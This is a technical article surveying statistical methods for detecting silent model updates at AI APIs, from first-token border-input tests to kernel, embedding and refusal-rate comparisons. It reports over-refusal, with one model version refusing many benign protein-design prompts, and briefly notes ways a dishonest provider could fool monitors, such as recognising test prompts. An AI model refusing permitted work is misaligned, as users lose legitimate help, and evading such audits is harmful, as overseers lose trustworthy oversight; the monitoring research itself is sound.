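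Public documentation rarely shows whether a model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored the disclosure practices of nine companies that serve their own models. All nine give their models dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a central list showing which version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek, for example, has offered the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has used it for several models. None of the nine publishes enough for an outsider to match an API response to the safety evaluation of the model that produced it. Among seven companies that host other developers' models, the main gaps were incomplete disclosure of quantization and of changes to the underlying models.

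### Why nearly tied tokens are so sensitive

Most APIs do not return log probabilities, so Chauvin and colleagues developed a second method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which needs only the output text. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most likely first token.

Suppose two tokens are possible and their logits differ by d. At temperature T, the first token has probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)). If an update changes the gap by a small amount δ, p changes by about p(1 − p)δ/T. The variance of a single sample is p(1 − p), so the squared ratio of signal to noise per sample is

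p(1 − p) δ² / T²

The number of samples a tester needs is inversely proportional to this ratio. If the tokens are tied, p is 1/2 at every temperature, and the ratio is δ²/(4T²), which grows without limit as the temperature falls. If they are not tied, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly as exp(−|d|/T), much faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio falls to zero.

For example, suppose an update widens the logit gap between the top two tokens by 0.01. If the tokens were tied, the favored token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25% at temperature 1, to 73% at temperature 0.01, and to 99.995% at temperature 0.001. If the gap was already 1, the probability rises from 73.1% to 73.3% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.01, it is almost exactly 100% both before and after the update, so no feasible number of samples would show the difference.

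Chauvin and colleagues prove the same result for a full vocabulary. As the temperature approaches zero, small changes become undetectable if a single token is most likely, but if tokens tie for most likely, detectability increases without limit for almost every direction in which the weights could move. The proof concerns very small changes to the weights, so experiments are needed to show how well the result applies to real updates.

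In theory, two logits should almost never be exactly equal, but Chauvin and colleagues found many apparent ties in practice. They attribute these to limited numerical precision, which rounds close logits to the same number, and to variation between runs, which can change which of two nearly equal logits is larger. This numerical noise complicates other comparisons, but it helps a tester find border inputs.

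### Finding and monitoring border inputs

B3IT first searches for border inputs, which are prompts that can produce more than one answer at temperature 0 or the lowest available. The tester sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers differ. Three tries will miss a prompt with two equally likely answers a quarter of the time, but a fourth try would make the search cheaper only if more than 75% of the prompts were border inputs. In the nine open models that Chauvin and colleagues tested, between 0.5% and 6% of prompts were border inputs. The tester then sends each border input 50 times to record which tokens it produces, and later sends it a few more times to check for a change.

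The simplest rule raises an alarm when a token appears in one set of responses and not in the other. If k tokens are equally likely and nothing has changed, the probability of a false alarm is at most

k(1 − 1/k)ⁿ + k(1 − 1/k)ᵐ

where n is the number of reference responses and m the number of new ones. Each term bounds the chance that one set misses at least one of the k tokens. The probability of missing a real change is at most aⁿbᵐ. Here a is the share of the old tokens that are still possible, and b is the share of the new tokens that were possible before. In the typical case, an update breaks a tie between two tokens and leaves only one. Then a is 1/2 and b is 1, so with 50 reference responses the tester almost never misses the change.

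False alarms are the bigger problem. With two tied tokens and three new responses, all three will be the same a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. Eight new responses bring this below 1%. Chauvin and colleagues kept three responses per prompt in their experiments but replaced the simple rule with a score. The score is the total variation distance between the old and new token frequencies, averaged over five prompts. For a balanced tie between two tokens, this distance averages 0.25 when nothing has changed and 0.5 when the model always returns one of them. A tester can set the alarm threshold between these values.

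On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, this set-up reached an AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year for hourly tests, and 0.87 when detecting a single step of fine-tuning. At the same cost, the best text-only alternative, the string-kernel test run at temperature 0, had an AUC of 0.61. It reached 0.88 at $67 a year. Sending five prompts 10 times each worked better than sending one prompt 50 times.

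Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs at 131 inexpensive live endpoints and found at least one at 78% of them. Prompts that were border inputs on one endpoint were more likely than other prompts to be border inputs on another endpoint serving the same model (an odds ratio of 2.40), but hardly more likely on an endpoint serving a different model (1.07). The tester must therefore search separately for each model. Leshin and colleagues point out that the tester may also have to search again after every change, because an update that breaks a tie also makes the prompt unsuitable for later tests. Scores from before and after a series of updates may therefore come from different prompts, which makes them hard to compare.

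### What an alarm means

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. Eight endpoints met this condition, which corresponds to about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. This is nearly three times the rate in the logprob study, but the two studies used different endpoints and rules, and eight events are too few for a reliable rate.

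One of the eight has a documented explanation. Together AI, a hosting company, says in its documentation that it automatically redirects requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with twice as many parameters. The switch happened on 29 January 2026, according to its changelog. A customer who kept using the old name without reading the documentation would have received answers from a model that the old model's safety evaluations did not cover.

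Another confirmed alarm had a much less serious cause. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to different hardware after a machine failed. Both alarms were correct, but only the replacement of the model gave customers an obvious reason to repeat safety evaluations, and they could not have told from an alarm alone which of the two had happened. An arbitrary prompt can reveal a change in the weights because the test is so sensitive, but that sensitivity also makes the response uninformative about behaviour. If the most likely token after "x" changes, the tester does not learn whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. Chauvin and colleagues accept this limitation and propose using their methods to trigger more detailed investigations. They also argue that providers should disclose any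 systematic change, whatever its cause.

A test that raises no alarm gives evidence only about the route its requests took. A provider could shorten its answers by making the end-of-response token more likely, which may leave the first token unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare, but a filter that acts only on requests about weapons would also leave the answer to "x" unchanged, and a request sent directly to an API does not pass through the system prompt of a product built on that API. B3IT also keeps its cost low by sending only 15 requests per test, so a single test would probably have missed Anthropic's routing error in the error's first weeks.

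Providers can also make the tests impossible or misleading. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, though not for requests to its own API. Two endpoints on Amazon's Bedrock service hide the model's reasoning, so customers cannot see the first token it generates. A dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and answer them with the old model, or store the old log probabilities and return them. Chauvin and colleagues expect that such deception would create inconsistencies elsewhere and damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

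Both methods also need a baseline collected while the endpoint was serving the right model. *KBF* (2026), a paper on auditing resellers that relay requests to other companies' models, leaves change-detection methods out of its comparison because a stable history of the claimed model is difficult to collect in that setting. If the reseller used a cheaper substitute from the start, there would be no change for a monitor to detect.

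### Checking responses against trusted weights

A tester who has the weights can avoid the baseline problem by comparing the provider's responses with those of the model that went through the safety evaluations. The DiFR method of Karvonen and colleagues does this with a shared random seed. Most serving software samples a token by adding random noise, scaled by the temperature, to every logit and choosing the token with the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so a tester who knows the seed can reproduce it. The tester runs the provider's response through a trusted copy of the model, adds the same noise, and scores each token by how far its total falls below the highest total. The score is zero if both sides choose the same token.

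Over 98% of tokens typically match exactly, so even a few mismatches can indicate a change. DiFR detected weights stored at 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing the model's intermediate results (the key-value cache) at 8 bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A variant needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, but it requires the provider to send compressed records of the model's internal activations along with the text.

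Without the seed, a verifier can measure how improbable the provider's tokens are under the trusted copy. This takes roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples for changes such as quantization. Karvonen and colleagues also showed that a provider can defeat the test by adjusting the temperature until the average improbability matches what the verifier expects. At temperature 0 the seed is unnecessary, so anyone can already check providers of open models at that setting, although a dishonest provider could serve the correct model there and a different one at other temperatures.

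Only the developer or someone else with access to the weights can run DiFR on a closed model. It is best suited to confirming that a change of hardware or serving software has left the evaluated model intact. When a developer has deliberately retrained the model, a mismatch with the old weights is expected, so detecting one provides no new information.

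## Distances between sampled responses: string kernels and embeddings

A tester who sees only text can learn more by comparing whole responses than by comparing first tokens. But two runs of an unchanged model rarely produce the same long response, so counting differing responses would flag every model as changed. The tester instead has to check whether responses from different versions are less alike than responses from the same version. This requires a measure of similarity between texts, and the choice of measure determines which changes the test can detect.

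### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function k that takes two responses and returns a larger number the more similar they are. If y and y′ are responses from the old version and z and z′ are responses from the new one, then

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

The first two terms are the average similarity within each version, and the third is twice the average similarity between versions. If the versions are identical, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. Some papers call this quantity the squared MMD. To estimate it, the tester averages over the sampled pairs without comparing any response with itself. With several prompts, the tester compares only responses to the same prompt and then averages over prompts.

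A kernel corresponds to a list of features of the text, and the MMD is the squared distance between the two versions' average features. An MMD test with that kernel therefore cannot detect an update that leaves every average feature unchanged, however many responses the tester collects.

### What each kernel counts as a difference

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared three kernels for text in *Model Equality Testing*. An invented example shows how they work. The old version answers a prompt with "I cannot help" and "I cannot assist", and the new version answers with "I can help" and "I can assist". Each word is one token.

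| Kernel | Similarity of two responses | Within old | Within new | Between | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if identical, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hamming | Number of positions with the same token | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| All substrings | Number of shared runs of consecutive tokens | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |

The exact-match kernel detects no difference because no response occurs twice. In theory it can detect any difference between two distributions, but only if the sample contains enough duplicates, and long responses rarely repeat. The all-substrings kernel can also detect any difference in theory and needs fewer samples, but it is slow to compute.

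The Hamming kernel is fast, but it compares only how often each token appears at each position. Suppose the old version answers "safe, proceed" half the time and "unsafe, stop" the other half, and an update changes these to "safe, stop" and "unsafe, proceed". The advice is now wrong every time, but each word appears in its position as often as before, so the Hamming MMD is exactly zero. The all-substrings kernel would detect the change because the word pairs are new.

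The Hamming kernel also exaggerates some harmless changes. If the new version puts one extra word at the start of each response, every later word shifts by one position and few still match.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues used these kernels to test whether an API serves the model its provider claims. Each set of prompts consisted of 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. They collected an average of 10 responses per prompt, or 250 from each version. They repeatedly compared the reference model with itself to find out how large the MMD gets by chance.

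The altered versions had weights stored at lower precision or carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%, the highest of the tests compared, but its power varied widely between models. The table gives the share of trials in which the Hamming test detected each change.

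| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.24 |

Power near 0.05 is no better than the false alarm rate, so with this sample size the test could not detect 8-bit weights in Gemma-2 9B or Llama-3.1 8B. A tester who relied on the median would put too much trust in a negative result for those models. The Hamming test was also weak at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Its power rose slowly as the sample grew, while other tests eventually detected that change every time.

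Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or computer code, and tested both fine-tuned models on Wikipedia prompts. The test's power exceeded 50% after a single pass through the data (42 training steps), even for the model trained on code. Training on Wikipedia text was detectable sooner. As with the first-token tests, a tester can detect fine-tuning without knowing what the training data contained.

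In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that served four Llama models through nine providers. Each audit cost less than $1. They flagged an endpoint only if its responses differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights that Meta had released. They flagged 11 of the 31, including all of Perplexity's. A flagged endpoint did not necessarily use different weights, because an incorrectly implemented temperature setting also changes the responses, and they found such errors easy to detect.

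The MMD also estimates the size of a change. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights (0.03) as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But a large distance does not necessarily mean a large change in quality. On a set of programming problems, the MMD between two endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in the difference between their accuracies. In one case, Perplexity's version and a 4-bit version of the same model had similar accuracies because both failed most problems, but the distance between them was large because the first wrote incorrect code and the second wrote nonsense.

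### How other text-based tests compare

Model Equality Testing is the string-kernel test that Chauvin and colleagues considered too expensive for continuous monitoring.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found lower power than Gao and colleagues did. The Hamming test's power stayed below 0.2 against quantized versions of three small models. It was higher for two 70-billion-parameter Llama models when every response came from the 8-bit version, but fell to about 0.05, the false-positive rate, when only 20% of responses did. Providers often introduce updates gradually, so a tester who runs the test early in a rollout may miss a change it would detect later.

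Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, spread their requests over more prompts. Their test needs a trusted copy of the old model that the tester can run locally:

1. Send each prompt once to the API, and sample 100 responses to it from the trusted copy.
2. Score every response with the trusted copy. At each position, the copy ranks all possible tokens by probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the rank of the token that appears in the response.
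3. Find what share of the 100 trusted responses score lower than the API's response, breaking ties at random.
4. Repeat for many prompts and test whether the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API serves the same model, its response is equally likely to rank anywhere among the trusted responses. If many of the shares are close to 1, the API is returning tokens to which the old model assigns low probability. If many are close to 0, the API's responses are more predictable than the old model's.

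Zhu and colleagues gave each method 100 API requests. Their rank-based test used 100 different prompts taken from real conversations, and the Hamming test sent each of 10 prompts 10 times. They varied the share of responses that came from an altered model and averaged each test's statistical power over all shares from 0 to 1. For 4-bit weights, average power ranged from 0.39 to 0.64 across three models with the rank-based test, and from 0.21 to 0.63 with the Hamming test. For 8-bit weights, neither test's average exceeded 0.16. Hidden system prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training were much easier to detect, with average power of at least 0.86 for the rank-based test and at least 0.75 for the Hamming test.

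A string kernel can give misleading results when responses differ in formatting. The Hamming test flagged Hugging Face's version of Mistral 7B in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19%. The API had omitted the space at the start of each response, which moved every character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the Hamming test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

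The rank-based test can also miss changes, because it reduces each response to its average rank. A response that gives dangerous instructions can have the same average rank as one that refuses to give them. Like DiFR, the test requires the old weights.

A tester without the weights can reduce each response to features that a person can interpret. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) measured features such as sentiment, variety of vocabulary and how often certain kinds of words appear. They compared each feature's distribution between two sets of texts with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This distinguished between several OpenAI models, using up to 2,000 generated texts of each type per model. A positive result also shows which feature has shifted. Testing many features produces more false alarms, so each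 feature needs a stricter significance threshold. With 20 features and an overall threshold of 0.05, each feature's p-value has to be below 0.0025.

No single statistic is best for every kind of change. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), a general study of two-sample tests, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton found that the statistics varied in which localised differences they were sensitive to. They note that the power of an MMD test depends heavily on the kernel. Tests can be combined, but the tester must choose the combination before seeing the results or correct for the extra comparisons.

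### Energy distance between embeddings

String kernels rate "I can't help with that" and "That isn't something I can assist with" as almost unrelated, though they mean nearly the same thing. Embeddings are meant to solve this problem. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and is trained to give texts with related meanings nearby vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Cosine distance is 1 minus this value.

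If a tester uses cosine similarity as the kernel, MMD compares only each version's average embedding, after every embedding is scaled to length 1. Suppose the old responses' embeddings are split evenly between two opposite directions, and the new ones between two opposite directions at right angles to the first pair. Both averages are zero, so the MMD is zero even though every response has changed.

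Energy distance avoids this problem. If Y and Y′ are the vectors of two old responses and Z and Z′ those of two new ones, then

energy distance = 2 E‖Y − Z‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖ − E‖Z − Z′‖

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. This is the MMD formula with the negative of the distance as its kernel. It is zero only when the two distributions of vectors are the same. In the right-angle example, the distance between versions averages 1.41 and the distance within each averages 1, so the energy distance is 0.83.

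Suppose each response's embedding is a single number, with values 1, 2 and 3 for three old responses and 2, 4 and 6 for three new ones. The nine distances between old and new responses average 2.22. The distances within the old set average 1.33, and those within the new set average 2.67. The estimated energy distance is 2 × 2.22 − 1.33 − 2.67 = 0.44.

With so few responses, the estimate depends heavily on chance. If the new responses had also been 1, 2 and 3, the estimate would have been −0.89, although the true energy distance is never negative. Six responses are also too few to establish that the model has changed. There are only 20 ways to divide them into two sets of three, and swapping the sets gives the same distance, so a permutation test cannot produce a p-value below 0.10.

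### Stability Monitor

Stability Monitor, a system built by Leshin and colleagues, is based on this statistic. It calculates the energy distance for each prompt and adds up the results. Each set of 800 short responses, which they call a fingerprint, provides far more data than the example above. The prompts are the same for every model and do not have to be replaced after an update.

To limit false alarms over many comparisons, Leshin and colleagues convert the p-values into e-values, which average at most 1 if the model has not changed. One standard conversion is 1/(2√p), which turns a p-value of 0.01 into 5 and a p-value of 1 into 0.5. If the comparisons are independent, the tester can multiply their e-values, and the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 while the model stays the same. Stability Monitor compares each new fingerprint with the same baseline, so its comparisons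 are not independent, and multiplying their e-values would not give this guarantee. Leshin and colleagues do not say how they combine the e-values.

They tested the system on models they hosted themselves, taking a fingerprint every hour. The five kinds of change were:

- a different model family (Qwen to Llama)
- a newer version (Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B)
- different serving software (vLLM to Transformers)
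- lower precision (a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 16 to 8 bits)
- a lower temperature (0.7 to 0.6)

The system detected the first four changes at the next fingerprint. Detecting the temperature change took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, which would be more than two days at one fingerprint every three hours. This change was hard to detect because lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 alters token probabilities only slightly. If two tokens have logits one unit apart, the more likely token's probability rises from 81% to 84%.

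Stability Monitor detected 8-bit weights immediately. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers, including one built on embeddings, to tell responses of quantized models from those of the originals, but even with 10,000 training responses from each version, accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, where guessing gives 50%. The classifiers judged each response separately, whereas Stability Monitor pools hundreds of responses and compares them prompt by prompt. Pooling can reveal a shift far too small to show in any single response. The two studies also used different models and prompts, so the method may not be the only reason for the difference.

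In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored several providers of the open model Kimi-K2. Nearly every fingerprint from DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. Each provider's fingerprints were more similar to its own earlier ones than to any other provider's. The alarm caused by Parasail's hardware switch is the only one in the paper that a provider confirmed.

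Three of the four named authors work for Project VAIL, the company behind the system. The paper gives no long-run false-alarm rate. It also does not name the embedding model, which makes the results hard to reproduce because embedding models differ considerably in what they detect.

### What an embedding loses or exaggerates

A simple case shows how the embedding affects the result. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, whose vectors are a distance d apart. If the old version gives the first response with probability p and the new one with probability q, the energy distance is

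2d(p − q)²

A fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 80% therefore gives 0.02d. The embedding model alone determines d, which can be small even when two responses have opposite meanings.

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested software that uses a cosine threshold to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. One instruction told staff to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness. Changing "withhold" to "administer" gave an instruction whose cosine similarity to the original was 0.9608, far above the software's alarm threshold of 0.60. The software missed all 56 changes of meaning, including changes from "must" to "should" and changed quantities. It also approved all 15 faithful rewordings, whose similarities ranged from 0.869 to 0.993.

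For vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.9608 corresponds to a distance of 0.28, and 0.869 to a distance of 0.51. By the formula above, an update that always reversed the drug instruction would have an energy distance of 0.56. An update that always replaced an instruction with the least similar of the faithful rewordings would have an energy distance of 1.02, so a tester who ranked updates by energy distance would rank this harmless update as a larger change than the reversal.

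Other embedding models show the same pattern. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) using the SONAR embedding model, adding "very well" to a long sentence gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) reports that GTE-large placed a reference answer very close to its negation. One explanation, from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), is that embedding similarity mainly reflects topic, which a statement shares with its negation.

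Frias's further experiments show that the embeddings responded to meaning, but the number of changed words usually had a larger effect. Across nine embedding set-ups, rewording a sentence moved its vector 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as reversing its meaning, in all 180 comparisons. But the reversed sentences shared about 72% of their words with the originals, and the reworded ones only 6%. When Frias compared sentences with similar word overlap, reversals moved the vector further in 29 of 36 comparisons. The exact ratios may not hold elsewhere, because the sentences were written within one project and there were only 10 pairs for each condition.

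In safety testing, distance measures make some changes much easier to miss than others. A refusal and a full answer to a dangerous request share few words, so an embedding will usually separate them. But a response that recommends the wrong dose or weakens a warning may differ from the correct one by a single word, so the measured distance may be small.

Numbers are a particular problem for embedding models. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in a number. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built on large language models averaged 56%, and older types 51%. Average accuracy varied by up to 12 percentage points depending on how the numbers were written.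 It was highest for decimals such as 0.5 and no better than chance for four-digit whole numbers. The experiment tested whether embeddings can match a number to a condition, which is harder than registering that a number has changed, so it does not show that two answers with different numbers have the same vector.

A change of format can have the opposite effect, so an update that turns paragraphs into bulleted lists could produce a large distance. Frias varied wording rather than layout, but a new layout may also alter much of the text without altering the advice. The missing space in Zhu and colleagues' experiment is direct evidence of this problem for string kernels. A tester can reduce it by removing formatting marks and extra spaces from both sets of responses before comparing them. The tester should also keep the result for the original text, because formatting can matter, as when the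 marks around GPT-4's code stopped it from running.

A two-sample test is less vulnerable to these failures than a fixed threshold. If the old version always writes "withhold" and the new one always writes "administer" in an otherwise identical sentence, the distances within each version are zero, so a permutation test will detect even a small distance between versions with a modest number of samples. When responses are long and vary freely in their wording, the same reversal is much harder to detect because the ordinary variation is larger than the change. Short responses reduce this variation but leave out whatever the model would have written later.

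A better embedding model helps only partly. In Frias's tests with matched word overlap, the two strongest models separated reversals from rewordings with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90, while the model in the audited software was close to chance. But when Frias put one of those two models into the software's check, the check still performed no better than chance, because the reversals in that test again shared more words with the originals than the rewordings did.

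Scores from different embedding models are also not interchangeable. Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, used three related embedding models to measure how much language models' responses change when a user rewords the prompt. All three ranked the language models in the same order, but their scores differed in size. A threshold set with one embedding model therefore cannot be reused with another, and a provider's update to a hosted embedding model could look like an update to the language model under test. Storing the text of the responses as well as their vectors lets the tester re-embed the old and new responses with the same model.

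## Changes in refusal rates and judge scores

Embedding distances and string kernels can show that two versions respond differently, but not whether the new version refuses less or gives more dangerous advice. To measure a particular behaviour, a tester can label every response for it, for example as a refusal or an answer, and compare the labels between versions. Two refusals with different wording then count as the same. However, labels cover only behaviours that someone thought to define. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and none of the company's deployment evaluations tracked flattery.

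### The refusal-rate delta

The refusal-rate delta is the share of prompts that the new version refuses minus the share that the old version refuses. Suppose each version responds once to the same 200 prompts, with these results:

| | New version refuses | New version answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old version refuses | 78 | 2 |
| Old version answers | 14 | 106 |

The old version refuses 80 of the 200 prompts (40%) and the new one refuses 92 (46%), so the delta is +6 percentage points. The delta equals (b − c)/n, where b is the number of prompts that only the new version refuses, c is the number that only the old version refuses, and n is the total number of prompts. Here it is (14 − 2)/200.

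A test that treats the two sets of responses as unrelated samples gives a p-value of about 0.23, which is no evidence of a change. That test is weak because most of the variation comes from the prompts, some of which both versions refuse and others both answer. Comparing the two versions' responses to the same prompt removes this variation.

McNemar's test makes the paired comparison by looking only at the prompts whose label flipped. If the update made no difference, a flip is equally likely to go either way, so the 16 flips are like 16 tosses of a fair coin. The chance that 14 or more land on the same side is 0.004, which is strong evidence of a change. With many flips, testers often use the approximation

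(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and treat values above 3.84 as significant at the 5% level. Here the value is 7.6.

Sampling each prompt several times and taking the majority label reduces chance label flips on borderline prompts. The tester should still count each prompt only once, because responses to the same prompt are not independent evidence.

### Flips that cancel out

Suppose the old and new versions each refuse 80 of the 200 prompts, but the new version refuses 15 that the old one answered and answers 15 that the old one refused. The refusal rate is unchanged, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1 because it only compares the number of changes in each direction. But if the 15 newly answered prompts are about weapons and the 15 newly refused ones are about common medicines, the model has become more dangerous and less useful.

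Dividing the prompt set into strata, each covering one kind of situation, reveals this change. Within the weapons stratum, all 15 flips are in the same direction, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.00006. If the tester does not know in advance which topics to separate, the total number of flips is still informative. If two runs of the old version disagree on only 6 of the 200 prompts, 30 flips between versions would be far above the noise floor.

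Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, simulated this problem with a small model's answers to 12,148 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. The correct answer was always "unknown", which counts as a refusal. When Rath moved refusals to different questions but kept their total the same, two aggregate scores detected the change in 13% and 10% of simulations. Two scores that compared the answers question by question detected it in 95% and 99%.

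Question-by-question scores need their own noise floor. Rath ran several unchanged models twice at temperature 0.3 and measured the share of refusals in one run that became stereotyped answers in the other. The share was under 1% for the models that refused most consistently and 27% for OLMo-2-1B, so a result of 27% after updating that model would not be evidence of a change.

### Three versions of Claude Opus

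*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals by Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 on 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts form 47 groups of three, and each group applies the same task to proteins of different risk. Benign prompts concern ordinary human proteins, borderline prompts concern proteins from serious pathogens, and dual-use prompts concern toxins or the most tightly regulated organisms. Each version responded to every prompt five times at temperature 0.7, and three judge models labelled the responses by majority vote.

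| Refusal rate | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All prompts | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.9% |

Between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the label flipped in six of 703 matched pairs of responses, three in each direction, and no prompt's majority label changed. Equal totals can also result from many offsetting flips, but the paired data contain only these six. If the 141 prompts were a random sample from a larger population, the majority label could still have changed for up to about 2% of that population without changing for any prompt in the sample.

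Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 112 pairs of responses changed from an answer to a refusal, and one changed from a refusal to an answer. By majority label, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and it answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Even if each prompt is counted only once, a split of 23 to 0 has a p-value of about 0.0000002.

The overall refusal rate rose by 15.9 points. Of the 23 newly refused prompts, 21 were benign and the other two were borderline, so the rise does not indicate an improvement in safety. Refusals of dual-use prompts could not increase, because Opus 4.5 already refused all of them. Weidener and colleagues summarise each version by subtracting its benign refusal rate from its dual-use refusal rate. This difference fell from 0.67 for Opus 4.6 to 0.23 for Opus 4.7, so the new version was much worse at distinguishing harmless requests from risky ones.

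The comparison depended on using the same system prompt throughout. Weidener and colleagues also tried four alternative system prompts on 36 of the prompts. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models tested this way, and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for three models from other developers. If a tester rewords the system prompt between versions, a difference in refusal rates may therefore come entirely from the new wording and not from a change in the weights.

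### Shifts on single topics

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals by topic. Every two weeks, it prompts OpenAI and DeepSeek models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. In September 2025, overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1.

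Refusal rates rose sharply on two topics. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's rate on pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while its rates on related topics stayed fairly stable and GPT-5's did not rise. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's rate on abortion pages rose from 0% to 20%. OpenAI had announced neither change. Dai and colleagues note that both topics were in the news at the time, but they have no evidence that the news caused the refusals.

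These percentages are based on very few pages. The rise on abortion came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". No topic has more than ten pages, so the rise on Israel is a net change of at most four pages. Even if four pages changed, all in the same direction, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.125. With 421 topics and several models, some topics will shift this much by chance.

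After GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion also rose, Dai and colleagues sent it a few pages another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular monitoring had never recorded a refusal of that page. Since the regular monitoring collects one response per page, it would record a page like this as answered in about a quarter of rounds. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase. The repeated runs support the new labels, but without 100 runs per page from before the change, they don't show how much the refusal probabilities changed.

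GPT-4.1 refused 173 pages (5.5%) in some rounds and answered them in others, a larger share than its refusal rate. Starting on 15 August, when a model refused a page as too long to repeat, the system shortened the page and asked again. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited length, so this mid-study change could lower its measured refusal rate without any update to the model.

### Recognising a refusal

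AI Watchman identifies refusals mainly by searching for phrases such as "I can't repeat", which Dai and colleagues collected from each model's first set of responses. Searching for listed phrases takes little compute and always gives the same text the same label, but it can miss refusals when an update changes how a model words them.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, measured the error from detecting refusals by their opening phrases. The study compared a list of typical refusal openings with the labels of two judge models on 7,664 prompts. For GPT-5 mini, the list gave a refusal rate of 32.8% and the judges 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, the list gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%, because the model often refused in a conversational style that the list missed. An update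 that moved a model from one style to the other could therefore produce a large false change in its measured refusal rate.

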